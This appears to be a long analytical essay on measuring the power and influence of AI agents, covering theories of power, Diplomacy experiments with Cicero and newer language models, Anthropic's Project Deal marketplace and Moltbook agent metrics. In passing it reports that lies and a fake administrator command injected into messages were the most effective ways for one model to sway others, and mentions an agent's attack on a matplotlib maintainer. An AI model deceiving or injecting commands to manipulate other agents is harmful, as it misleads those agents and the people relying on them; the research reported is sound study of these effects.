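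One of the warning signs RAND lists is how often humans override an AI's recommendations. But if managers never override an agent, it may be running the department, or it may be telling them what they already think. Boudreaux describes a personal habit of writing down one's own ideas before asking the model, which would help to distinguish the two cases. If a manager does this every time, the firm has a record of when she and the agent disagreed at first, and can check which of them changed position.

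Barry distinguished power from decisiveness. In his account, an actor has more power if it can overcome a wider range of opposing preferences. The agent in the second row might be able to beat a united committee but never face one, so its 5 points don't show that it is weaker than the agent in the third row. In Barry's terms, a country whose interests happen to match those of the United States is luckier than its neighbor, but not necessarily more powerful.

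Keith Dowding extended the idea to *systematic luck*, meaning that the way society works regularly gives some groups what they want without their acting. He reads Crenson's steel towns this way. A successful campaign for cleaner air would have benefited everybody in Gary, whether or not they had joined it, so few people had reason to campaign, and US Steel benefited. East Chicago acted early partly because it had an unusually determined public official.

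Lukes and Haglund object that businesses constrain politicians merely by carrying on as usual, since votes depend on the state of the economy. They also argue that political choices can make businesses' advantage larger or smaller, citing income distribution and welfare provision in Scandinavia. Barry also disagreed with Dowding on this point. The dispute is partly about the word "luck", but it also raises the practical question of whether the outcome would follow the company's wishes if those wishes changed.

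### Can an agent have power without doing anything?

Abizadeh's main example is a mafia godfather whose men guess his wishes and carry them out without a word from him. They kill a police officer who is building a case against him, though he doesn't know the officer exists. Barry insisted on separating people who do well by exercising power from "the passive beneficiaries of the activities of others". By that distinction the godfather is a passive beneficiary, because he did not exercise any power. Abizadeh replies that the godfather still has power, because his men would try to bring about whatever he wanted. Abizadeh calls this *elicitory* power.

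The test excludes ordinary good fortune. If a neighbor happens to splash water on your dry garden, you benefit, but the neighbor would have splashed it whatever you wanted. Someone with a reliable supply of clean water benefits every day but has no elicitory power over it, because the pipes would keep delivering water even if that person came to prefer another drink.

Abizadeh seems right about the godfather, and a strict reading of Barry seems wrong. The godfather's wishes cause the outcome even though his actions don't, and anyone who could change his wishes would change what happens.

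Another case is less convincing. A small business owner wants low taxes but can't leave town for family reasons. Hundreds of similar owners could leave, so the government keeps taxes low to retain them. Abizadeh says the owner who is stuck has power too, because his preferences vary with the others': if they all came to want better schools and higher taxes to pay for them, he would want the same, and the government would make those changes.

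But if he alone changed his mind, taxes would stay where they were. His wishes match the outcome because both depend on the other owners, much as an agent's umbrella reminders match the rain because both depend on the weather. Abizadeh says one purpose of the concept of power is to identify people whose preferences are worth influencing. There would be no point in lobbying this man, so for that purpose Barry's word "luck" fits him better than "power".

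An AI agent could have influence without acting if employees, or other agents, can see its targets and start working toward them unasked. To measure this influence, a test should change the agent's goal and keep everyone else's the same. For example, a firm could block the agent's outgoing messages and payments for a week, change the target it displays, and see whether other people's work shifts. If it does, the agent has influence that would not appear in any log of its actions. This test compares the agent with the same agent given a different goal, whereas Dahl compared an agent acting with the same agent not acting.

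### What an empty record shows

An effect that the agent caused shows that the agent could produce it at the time. One success might be a fluke, but repeated success soon makes that unlikely. If an agent without the ability would succeed by chance one time in ten, its chance of succeeding five times in a row is 1 in 100,000. The agent may since have lost the ability, for example because a bank restricted its access.

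An empty record is much harder to interpret, because its meaning depends on how likely the agent was to act if it could. Let p be the probability, before looking at the log, that the agent has a certain ability, and let q be the chance that an agent with the ability would visibly use it in a given month. If agents without the ability never produce the effect and the months are independent, then after n quiet months

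P(able) = p(1 − q)ⁿ / [p(1 − q)ⁿ + (1 − p)].

With p at 50% and a log that has been quiet for a year, the results are as follows.

| Chance that an able agent acts in a given month (q) | Probability that this agent is able after 12 quiet months |
| --- | --- |
| 30% | 1% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 0% | 50% |

The log is identical in every row. If an agent would have been eager to act, a quiet year is strong evidence that it can't. If it has no reason to act, or is waiting for some condition, the year provides little or no evidence. The log doesn't contain q, which depends on the agent's goals and opportunities. Dahl's eight school decisions had this problem, since the notables had little reason to take part.

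An agent that has done nothing may therefore be unable, unwilling or waiting. Giving it a reason to act can rule out inability. If the finance department tells the purchasing agent to place a $500 order and the supplier ships the goods, the agent was able to buy at least that much, and its inactivity in November had some other cause. If the order fails, the agent may lack the ability, or it may not have tried. Even a successful order doesn't show whether the agent had no use for the $2 million in November or was waiting for a better time to spend it.

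## What happened when AI agents were measured both ways?

A $500 test order checks one ability of one agent. Two larger experiments recorded what AI agents held and, separately, what they got others to do. One team studied how an AI communicates in a board game, and the other ran a secondhand market in which AI agents did all the haggling. Neither team was trying to measure power. In the game, the AI gained more territory than the human players did but was less persuasive. In the market, agents with the same budget got different prices for the same goods.

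### Counting persuasion in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players each run a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 34 supply centers, and the number a player holds limits how many armies and fleets they can keep. Each player starts with three or four centers, and a player who holds 18 wins. Every turn begins with private talks, in which promises aren't binding, and then all the players submit their orders at once. The powers are fairly evenly matched at the start, so a player needs allies to get ahead.

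In the board game Diplomacy, anyone can count a player's supply centers on the board, but the count doesn't show how the player got them. Cicero, an AI that Meta built in 2022, combined a language model with a planning system and scored more than twice the human average in an online league. That score could have come from good moves, persuasive messages or both.

To separate the two, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues ran 24 games with two to four humans in each and Cicero in the other seats (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024). Before each round of talks, the humans entered the moves they planned. The researchers could log Cicero's plans too, because it chooses its moves before it writes its messages. After the talks, they recorded everyone's final orders.

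Suppose player i suggests a move a to player j. Let Iⱼ be the moves that j intended before the talks and Fⱼ the orders that j finally gave. Then

Per = 1 if a is in Fⱼ and a is not in Iⱼ, and Per = 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose Germany plans to send a fleet to the North Sea, and England suggests moving it to Sweden. If the fleet goes to Sweden, England has persuaded Germany. England scores nothing if Germany had already planned on Sweden, so an agent that only recommends what others already intend to do would score zero.

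The baseline is the plan before the talks, which has the usual weakness of a starting state because Germany might have changed its mind anyway, or because of a message from France. The measure also misses cases where a player talks someone into keeping a plan, and it gives a trivial move the same weight as one that decides the game. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, estimates how much each side would gain from a proposed deal, to catch offers that are too good to be true. Those estimates could also be used to weight persuaded moves by their value.

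To find the suggestions in 27,665 messages, the researchers trained a program to turn English into formal statements about who would move where. They checked its results on a sample of about 4,800 messages. For persuasion, its precision was 0.81 (81% of the cases it flagged were real) and its recall was 0.72 (it found 72% of the real cases). At those rates, there are about 113 real cases (81/0.72) for every 100 it flags, so the total is somewhat too low. The undercount may be larger for humans than for Cicero, because the program looks back only one message and people often reach an agreement over a long exchange.

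### More centers, less persuasion

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had been equally likely to win, and it would have won 20 or more only about 1% of the time. For each of the seven countries, Cicero finished with more supply centers on average than humans did.

| Country | Humans' average centers at the end | Cicero's average centers at the end |
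| --- | --- | --- |
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

(Some of these averages rest on very few games. Only five of the human seats were England.)

Humans and Cicero tried to persuade someone in about the same share of their messages, around 8%. Their success rates were quite different.

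| Who made the suggestion | Success rate with humans | Success rate with Cicero |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

Cicero held more supply centers than the human players, but its attempts to persuade humans succeeded about half as often as a person's. Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that Cicero wins through strategy and has not mastered communication.

But a success rate measures skill, while influence exercised is a total over a period, so it also depends on the number of attempts. Cicero sent nearly twice as many messages per seat as the humans did. If 8% of its 6,960 messages to humans were attempts and 10.9% of those attempts worked, Cicero changed about 61 human moves. By the same calculation, the 2,276 messages humans sent one another changed about 38. Both totals come to roughly 0.6 moves per seat. The 8% is approximate, so these figures are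 rough, but they suggest that Cicero made up for being less persuasive by asking more often.

Distrust may also explain some of the gap in success rates. The researchers told the players that a computer was taking part, and the players got better at identifying it as the game went on. The players thought 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages from other humans. Yet Cicero seems to have broken its word to humans less often than they broke theirs to one another, though this comparison is shaky because the program used to detect broken promises was wrong in about half the cases it flagged. The same suggestions might have worked better if the players had believed a person was making them.

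### Did the talking win any territory?

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played every seat. In each game, three randomly chosen seats could send messages and the other four stayed silent. In a third of the games those three sent Cicero's normal messages, in another third only their messages about moves got through, and in the rest the software replaced their messages with random ones from old games.

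Playing France instead of Russia, the median country, added 2.8 supply centers by the end of the game (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). The best kind of communication, messages about moves only, added 0.2 compared with random messages (−0.5 to 0.9). The estimated effect of country was therefore 14 times as large. The number of centers held at the start would not have predicted France's advantage, because France starts with three and Russia is the only country that starts with four. As with Luxembourg's vote, the value of a holding depended on its position among the others.

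The 0.2 comes from games without humans, and Cicero was the hardest player to persuade in the other experiment, where it took up only 7.0% of suggestions from copies of itself. The interval also includes an effect of almost a whole center. The result shows that Cicero could gain territory without much help from what it said, but these games can't show whether a persuasive player gains territory among humans.

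The persuasion count covers only influence through suggestions, so it doesn't show that Cicero had large holdings but little influence. An army that captures Vienna changes the outcome for Austria whether or not anyone was persuaded, and fear of that army may also change other players' plans. A full flow measure would have to compare each game with one in which somebody else played Cicero's seat.

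### Newer models

Cicero needed special training on human games, but three years later general-purpose language models could play the full game of Diplomacy without any. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, had each model play France 20 times against six copies of the same small model. The score combines how many years the model survived and how many centers it held, with a bonus for winning early. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 41.2, Kimi-K2 was close behind at 40.6, and the lowest score was 29.4. Every model started with the same holdings and faced the same opponents, so the differences come from how well each one turned its holdings into territory, plus some luck.

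Changing the instructions also had a large effect. Small models tended to leave their units where they were. When the researchers firmly instructed one of them to attack, it captured nearly twice as many centers, and its wins rose from 3 in 10 games to 9 in 10. Every's *To improve LLMs coach them like athletes in an arena* reports a similar jump for GPT-5. The model started with the same number of centers under both prompts, so a count taken before the first move would not have shown the difference.

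Talking sometimes seemed to affect an agent's territory less than one would expect, or even to reduce it. With messages switched off, o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points, which is unlikely to be chance. With messages on, it led by only 0.65 points, which could easily be chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 made friends and then became reluctant to take their territory. Kimi-K2 may also have gained more from talking than o3 did, and the difference between their scores is compatible with both explanations.

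Goodwill may also fall as holdings grow. Every model except Claude Opus 4 rated its relations with the other powers much worse as it gained centers. A player with 12 centers can threaten its neighbors more than a player with 5 can, but they may be less willing to listen to it.

One of Duffy and colleagues' tests comes close to holding an agent's resources constant while measuring its influence. They saved a position in which all six other players regarded Turkey as an enemy, and replayed a single round of talks from it many times, so Turkey always had the same pieces. Turkey's task was to improve those relations. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 did this best, while GPT-4.1-mini achieved almost nothing by ordinary persuasion. Lies and apologies worked much better than reasoning or appeals to fairness. A fake administrator's command, inserted into a message to make the other model obey, produced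 the largest shifts. However, the test recorded whether the other players stopped calling Turkey an enemy, not whether they stopped attacking it, and one small model played all six of them.

Scores for later models exist but are harder to interpret. CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena* puts Gemini 3 Pro first of 15 models with 60%, just ahead of o3 and Claude Opus 4.5, without defining the percentage. In *Age of LLM* (2026), 15 models played 54 matches of a different strategy game, which has only two players and includes nuclear weapons. They negotiated constantly and almost never trusted each other, and the only messages that ever led to a victory were ultimatums. An ultimatum works because of the weapons behind it, so its influence rests directly on holdings. The rules probably explain much of this. With only two players, a win for one is a defeat for the other, so neither has much reason to believe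 what the other says, and there is no third player to recruit. (A match can also end in a draw if both sides agree to peace, but that happened only once.)

All these newer opponents were AI models, so the games don't show whether a current model would still be only half as persuasive as a human player. It would probably be more persuasive than that. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now persuades better than expert humans in written conversation, though outside Diplomacy. Cicero's 10.9% is best read as a result for a 2022 system.

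### Do players who negotiate more gain more?

If persuasion wins territory, players who negotiate well should gain more centers. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, December 2025) tested this on 4,000 online games between humans. A language model labeled every message for eight tactics, and the researchers compared each player's use of them with the centers that player gained or lost in that game year.

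| Tactic | Correlation with centers gained in the year |
| --- | --- |
| Discussing moves | 0.24 |
| Building rapport | 0.20 |
| Sharing information about others | 0.18 |
| Reasoning | 0.18 |
| Apologizing | 0.18 |
| Complimenting | 0.15 |
| Reassuring | 0.15 |
| Sharing personal thoughts | 0.13 |

All eight correlations are positive, and with so much data, none is likely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues call them strong, but that seems overstated, since a correlation of 0.24 means that the tactic accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. Models that used all the tactics together to predict whether a player would gain were right about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for the simplest guess.

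Much of the pattern may just reflect that successful players write more, since every tactic becomes more common as messages get longer. After Li and colleagues adjusted for length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with larger gains, but reassurance, sharing information and personal thoughts were associated with smaller ones. They infer that players distrust emotional appeals. That explanation doesn't fit very well, because they also class rapport as an emotional appeal, and it had almost the largest positive effect.

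A bigger problem is that strength may produce negotiation, rather than the reverse. A player with ten armies has more moves to discuss than a player with three, and more neighbors who want to know what those armies will do. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing eventual winners and losers at times when they held the same number of centers. Winners still used more of the tactics, most clearly with five or six centers, where the difference was 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. With nine or ten centers, there was no reliable difference on their main test.

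That comparison helps, but players with the same number of centers can be in different positions. One player with five centers may be about to capture a sixth, while another is about to lose two, and the first has more to arrange with allies. The experiment with Cicero avoided this problem by choosing at random who could talk, which is hard to do with 4,000 games that people have already played.

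The tactic labels also record only attempts at influence, such as building rapport or giving reasons, while the yearly gain records what happened to the player's stock. Li and colleagues did not measure the step in between, which is whether any message changed another player's orders. They also had three language models write replies in these games and trained them to sound more like successful humans. The models' style moved closer to the human one, but the researchers did not test whether the trained models would win more territory.

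### Project Deal

The second experiment gave each agent the same starting budget of $100. In December 2025, Anthropic recruited 69 of its employees to trade their belongings through AI agents. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the results. Claude, Anthropic's model, interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to bargain. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Anthropic's Slack workspace without checking with the employees.

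Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In Runs A and D, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In Runs B and C, each person's agent had a 50% chance of using Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants knew that only one run would count, but they didn't know which one or that the models differed. Run A was the one that counted. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people brought in the goods and exchanged them.

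Because the models were assigned at random, Anthropic could compare the same people's trades, and the same items, under both models. The table gives the estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the model had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- |
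| Deals completed per person | +2.07 | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | +6.6 percentage points | 0.057 |
| Price when the agent sells | +$2.68 | 0.030 |
| Price when the agent buys | −$2.45 | 0.015 |
| Owner's satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | +0.22 | 0.378 |

Two extra deals is a lot in this market, where the average agent in Run A took part in about 5.4 as buyer or seller. The price effects are large too, since the average item cost about $20. For 44 items, Opus was the seller in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, and Opus got $3.64 more on average (p = 0.011). The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after several agents bid on it. Haiku started the same ruby at $40, and a buyer negotiated the price down to $35.

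An inventory of resources taken before trading began would have listed $100 and access to the same Slack channel for every agent. By that measure, a person's Opus agent and Haiku agent were equals, yet one got better prices than the other both when buying and when selling. Both models had the same resources and the same task, so of Baldwin's two explanations for unrealized power, only poor conversion fits.

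The better model's advantage depended on which model it bargained against. Opus got $2.68 more for an item as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. If these effects simply add up, an item sold by Opus to Haiku fetched $5.13 more than the same item sold by Haiku to Opus, but a sale between two Opus agents fetched only 23 cents more than one between two Haikus. As at Dowding's auction, the advantage comes from being ahead of the rival, so a firm that tested its agent only against copies of itself would find no bargaining advantage.

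### The people who lost out didn't report it

After the trading, Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four runs and asked them to rate the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Participants were slightly more satisfied with Opus, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

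Lobbyists may have reasons to misreport influence, as Dür found, but these participants had little to gain from it. They probably just couldn't tell how their agents compared with others. Someone who sees a bike sell for $38 can't know that another agent would have got $65 unless the other sale is shown beside it, and even then participants had whole bundles of purchases and sales to compare.

Still, "didn't notice" slightly overstates the evidence. Of the 28 participants who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus run higher and 11 ranked the Haiku run higher. With so few people, the split would have had to be at least 20–8 to be statistically significant. The average fairness rating could also hide unfairness. If the scale runs from "unfair to the buyer" to "unfair to the seller", an agent that got the better of both buyers and sellers would pull the ratings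 in opposite directions and leave the average near 4.

Even so, it seems clear that a survey would have been a poor way to find the weaker agents. An auditor who relied on the budgets and the owners' opinions would have found that the two measures agreed, and would have missed a price difference of more than 10%.

Participants' instructions seemed to matter less than the model. Some participants told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold or on what a buyer paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mostly because they had asked for higher prices to begin with. In Diplomacy, by contrast, a more aggressive prompt tripled a model's wins. Perhaps that prompt corrected a specific mistake, leaving units idle, while the bargaining agents were making no comparable mistake. Anthropic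 mentions other research in which prompting did affect how well agents bargained, so the question remains open.

An agent can also complete more deals without doing more for its owner. One participant's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already had. Another agent, told it could buy itself a present for under $5, offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. Both purchases count as completed deals.

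Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot. The participants were volunteers from one company trading cheap goods with colleagues, so they had reasons to be nice that strangers don't have. The models were randomly assigned but the trades were not, so if Opus was better at finding promising deals, the price estimates may overstate how well it bargained. Finding a keen buyer is also a way to get a better price, so this problem affects the explanation for Opus's advantage more than whether it had one. The results show that agents with equal resources can have unequal influence, but not how large the gap would be in a salary negotiation, or whether an agent that gets $27 more for a bike could also get a manager to change suppliers. Newsroom America's *Yale Analysis of 15,000 Simulated Negotiations Asks* (2026) describes a far larger comparison of five leading models, but its negotiations were simulated,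 while Project Deal involved people with real belongings to sell.

### Is the model itself a holding?

Someone who favors counting resources could say that the agents in Project Deal never had equal holdings, because some ran on Opus and others on Haiku. On this view, an auditor should have listed the model along with the $100. Dowding's idea of a resource is probably broad enough to include the model.

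It is a fair point, and the model is easy to add to the inventory. But listing "Haiku 4.5" doesn't show how valuable the model is as a resource. Someone has to learn that by observing what agents with that model achieve, so valuing the entry depends on a flow measure taken earlier or elsewhere.

Duffy and colleagues compared the models' Diplomacy scores with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers, and found a correlation of 0.65. An auditor who knew only these ratings could therefore have made a fair guess at the order in which the models would finish, with some mistakes. For example, Llama 3.3 70B had one of the lowest ratings of the 12 models but came sixth, ahead of Qwen3-235B, which had a much higher rating.

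## Do accounts, followers and reputation scores track influence online?

Few AI agents have a rating on a site like Chatbot Arena, but every agent with a social media account has public counts of its followers and posts and, on some sites, a reputation score. An auditor can collect these numbers quickly. Researchers were asking how well such numbers track influence long before AI agents had their own accounts.

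### Followers on Twitter

For *Measuring User Influence in Twitter* (2010), Cha, Haddadi and colleagues collected data on almost 55 million accounts in August 2009, with Twitter's permission. They kept the 6,189,636 that had posted at least ten tweets and had a valid name. For each, they counted followers, retweets (how often other users passed on its posts) and mentions (how often other users wrote its name). The follower count is a stock, measured on the day of collection, while retweets and mentions are flows, added up since Twitter began in 2006.

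They then ranked the accounts on each measure and compared the rankings. If xᵢ and yᵢ are account i's ranks on two measures and N is the number of accounts, Spearman's rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ(xᵢ − yᵢ)² / (N³ − N).

It is 1 if both measures put the accounts in the same order and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Measures compared | All accounts | Top 10% by followers | Top 1% by followers |
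| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Followers and retweets | 0.549 | 0.122 | 0.109 |
| Followers and mentions | 0.638 | 0.286 | 0.309 |
| Retweets and mentions | 0.580 | 0.638 | 0.605 |

Cha and colleagues attribute the high correlations in the first column to ties. Many of the least-followed accounts also had no retweets or mentions, so they tied for the bottom rank on all three measures. Suppose five of ten users have no followers or retweets, and the other five have many of both, but their follower ranks are unrelated to their retweet ranks. The rank correlation is above 0.85 across all ten users, but zero among the five with followers.

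Part of the drop comes from looking only at the top 10% of accounts by followers. These accounts differ less in followers than accounts in general do, and a narrower range weakens almost any correlation. If the ranks followed a standard bell-curve pattern, this selection alone would cut the correlation with retweets from 0.549 to about 0.27 and the correlation with mentions from 0.638 to about 0.34. The observed correlation for mentions, 0.286, is not far below that estimate, but the one for retweets is less than half its estimate. Among popular accounts, then, follower count is a weak guide to who gets mentioned and a very weak guide to who gets retweeted.

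Only two accounts, Ashton Kutcher's and Puff Daddy's, made the top 20 for all three of followers, retweets and mentions. News organizations and sites that collect links had the most retweets, while celebrities had the most mentions. Follower counts also include some people who follow back out of politeness and never read the account's posts.

Past retweets were a better predictor of new ones. Cha and colleagues picked out 13,219 users who had tweeted about three big news stories of 2009: the Iranian election, swine flu and Michael Jackson's death. Among the 10% with the most followers, users' retweet ranks on any two of the stories had a correlation of between 0.48 and 0.55. Some of that correlation may arise only because people who post a lot get retweeted a lot on every subject.

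Retweet counts also overstate influence, because nobody subtracted the sharing that would have happened anyway. A user who retweets a CNN headline, for example, would often have passed on the same news from another source.

### How many agents are on Moltbook?

Moltbook, a social network modeled on Reddit where only AI agents can post, opened in late January 2026. Many of its agents run on OpenClaw, the software behind the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. Within three weeks, the homepage showed more than 2.8 million agents. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, counted how many of them had posted.

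| Period in 2026 | Agents that posted | Average comments per post |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 27 to February 6 | 32,644 | 31.7 |
| February 7 to 9 | 6,178 | 8.3 |
| February 10 to 16 | 6,926 | 1.7 |

The posts counted came from at most 45,748 agents, the total if no agent posted in more than one period. That is 1.6% of the 2.8 million agents listed on Moltbook's homepage. The count leaves out spam, posts that Moltbook had deleted, and agents that only commented or voted. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten datasets and found 148,335 agents in roughly the first month, about 5% of the homepage number.

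The homepage figure also doesn't fall when agents go quiet, because their accounts stay in the total. In the last of the three periods, about one registered agent in 400 posted anything, and more than half of the posts got no comments. A silent account may still have power, since its agent could start posting at any time. But a registration doesn't show that the account still has a running agent, or ever had one if somebody registered it just to inflate the total.

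### Is karma a stock or a flow?

Moltbook gives each agent a score called karma, which rises when other agents upvote its posts and comments and falls when they downvote them. *Exploring Agent Interactions in MoltBook through Social Network Analysis* (Ting, Minetaki and colleagues, 2026) compared karma with followers in a sample of 3,050 posts and 5,839 comments. An agent's follower count had a correlation of 0.43 with its karma and 0.25 with its number of posts. Squaring these correlations shows that karma accounts for about 18% of the variation in followers, and the number of posts for about 6%.

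Both figures are less reliable than Cha and colleagues' results. The sample is small, and the network statistics that Ting and colleagues report imply that only about 380 agents were interacting in it. They also used ordinary correlations rather than rank correlations, so a few giant accounts can dominate the result. Accounts are that uneven in Feng and colleagues' data. Among the agents they ranked, all with karma above zero, the top agent had about 14.6 million karma and half had 5 or less.

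Ting and colleagues read the 0.43 as a sign of trust, with agents choosing to follow others that have good records. The effect could equally run the other way, because an agent with more followers has more readers who might upvote it. Ting and colleagues also think the 0.25 sets agents apart from people, who supposedly gain followers by posting more. Yet Cha and colleagues tried the number of tweets as a measure of influence on Twitter and dropped it because it ranked robots highest.

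Is karma something an agent holds, or a record of what it has done? In form it is a stock, since anyone can read it off at a given moment. But it is built entirely out of past votes:

karma now = karma a week ago + upvotes since then − downvotes since then.

A reputation score is the sum of the votes an agent's posts have received, just as a bank balance is the sum of past deposits and withdrawals. But votes record approval, and an upvote doesn't show that a post changed anything.

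Unlike a bank balance, karma doesn't go down when it is used, and it doesn't expire. Suppose one agent's karma rises from 9,000 to 9,010 in a week while another's rises from 400 to 900. The first agent still has far more karma, but the second received 50 times as much approval that week. The weekly gain is the better measure for an auditor who wants to know which agent matters now, and calculating it takes only two readings of an agent's public karma total.

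Karma is to some extent a holding in the fuller sense, a means to future influence, because Moltbook's homepage has a leaderboard based on karma and a place on it presumably brings readers. Followers are a more direct means, since each of them may see the agent's next post. Both are stocks, not flows, because each is a running total of past events (for followers, decisions to follow minus decisions to stop). They differ in how much use an agent can make of them.

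Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Prompt*, combined several such numbers into one score. They gave karma a weight of 20% and the ratio of followers to accounts followed 15%, and divided the rest among a verified email address, a link to a human owner and the ratio of comments to posts. The top 40% of agents by this score averaged 2.71 upvotes, and the bottom 40% averaged 1.73. Because karma is itself calculated from upvotes, this comparison is not quite the independent check on the score that Zerhoudi and colleagues take it to be.

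They also point out a more basic problem with crediting agents for anything that happens on Moltbook. An agent's owner could have privately told it exactly what to post, so outsiders can't tell from a post whether the idea was the agent's own. They find one partial exception. If an agent comments on a news event sooner than a person could have typed an instruction, the comment was probably its own, but a slower comment could be either the agent's idea or its owner's.

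### Do agents respond to upvotes?

If upvotes change what agents do, then upvoting an agent is a small exercise of power over it. Two studies of Moltbook's first weeks seem to disagree about whether upvotes have this effect.

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether agents move toward the kind of post that does well. They took each agent's posts in blocks of ten and used a language model to turn every post into a list of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings lie close together. In each block they averaged the three posts with the best scores and, separately, the three with the worst. They then checked whether the next ten posts were closer to the first average and further from the second:

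net progress = (change in distance from the worst posts) − (change in distance from the best posts).

If the distance from the worst posts rises from 0.20 to 0.22 and the distance from the best falls from 0.20 to 0.17, net progress is 0.02 − (−0.03) = 0.05. An agent that learned from its votes would have positive net progress, but Li and colleagues got results centered on zero. The results were nearly the same when they randomly shuffled the scores among the ten posts as a baseline, so it made little or no difference to the agents' later writing which posts had received the votes.

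Comments had no more effect than votes. After an agent commented on another's post, the commenter's next 20 posts were no more similar to that post than its previous 20. Li and colleagues also looked for lasting leaders using PageRank, which scores an agent highly if other high-scoring agents respond to it. A few agents stood out on any given day, but they were different agents on different days.

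Feng and colleagues concluded that agents respond strongly to social rewards. They found each agent's most upvoted post and calculated what share of all its posts came afterward. Among roughly 45,000 agents with positive karma, the share was about 60% for those with the most karma and about 35% for those in the middle. They also compared each agent's posts with its persona, the short self-description on its profile. Among 9,214 agents with a usable persona, the average similarity between persona and posts was 0.345 before the most upvoted post and 0.256 after it, and 71% of the agents moved away from their persona.

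The findings of these two studies could both be true. An agent can post more often without changing what it posts, and Li and colleagues' test would not detect this. An agent can also drift from its persona without moving toward anything popular.

The baselines matter more. Feng and colleagues treat a share above 50% as a sign that the reward led to more posting. But suppose upvotes have no effect and an agent's best post is equally likely to be any of its n posts. The average share that comes afterward is then

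(n − 1) / 2n,

which is 33% for an agent with three posts, 45% for one with ten and 49.5% for one with a hundred. Agents with more karma have probably posted more, so much of the climb from 35% would appear even if every agent ignored its votes. Only the stretch from 50% to 60% needs another explanation. Timing could supply it, since Moltbook was at its liveliest in the first days and a hit from January leaves most of an agent's posts still to come. That is plausible rather than established, because average upvotes per post fell much less than comments did.

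Timing is also a problem for the persona result. Feng and colleagues found that similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 to 0.476 over an agent's first week, in a comparison that didn't take popular posts into account. These figures include comments and cover a different group of agents, so their levels aren't comparable with 0.345. In addition, 57% of the posts in their data were machine-formatted entries for a token-trading scheme, most of them from a single day, February 9. Unless the test left these out, an agent that had a popular post in January and joined the scheme in February would count as drifting from its persona because of upvotes.

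Li and colleagues' test is better controlled, but it may have had little to detect. Posts in Chen and colleagues' first period averaged about 2.4 upvotes, so the best three posts out of ten may have beaten the worst three by only a vote or two, which is too little for an agent to learn much from. The test also needs at least 20 posts from an agent, but the average agent in MoltNet made 7.

On balance, there is no good evidence yet that votes on Moltbook steer what agents write, and it is unclear whether votes make them write more. Feng and colleagues' data could help settle it. If they picked a random post for each agent, treated it as the most upvoted one and ran the same calculations, the difference between the two results would be any real effect of upvotes. Assigning upvotes at random would give stronger evidence.

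### How far does a campaign spread?

Influence is harder to measure in covert campaigns, because the accounts are fake and the audience can't be interviewed. In 2020 Ben Nimmo, then at the analysis firm Graphika, proposed grading a campaign by how far its material spreads. His Brookings paper, *The Breakout Scale*, sets out six categories.

| Category | How far the campaign gets |
| --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform |
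| Two | One community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it calls for violence |

The grade doesn't depend on how many accounts and followers the campaign controls. A network of 5,000 fake accounts that talk only to one another is in Category One, while a single account that a senator quotes is in Category Five. Investigators can grade a campaign as soon as they find it, using evidence that others can check. They don't have to measure any change in the targets' behavior, which Brookings presents as an advantage.

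The scale's main limitation is that it measures a flow of attention, and nothing up to Category Five depends on anyone having been persuaded. The attack on the matplotlib maintainer was not a political campaign, but it would reach at least Category Four because news sites covered it, even though the project never accepted the agent's code. Category Six oddly combines policy responses, which are effects, with calls for violence, which are only part of the material and count even if nobody acts on them.

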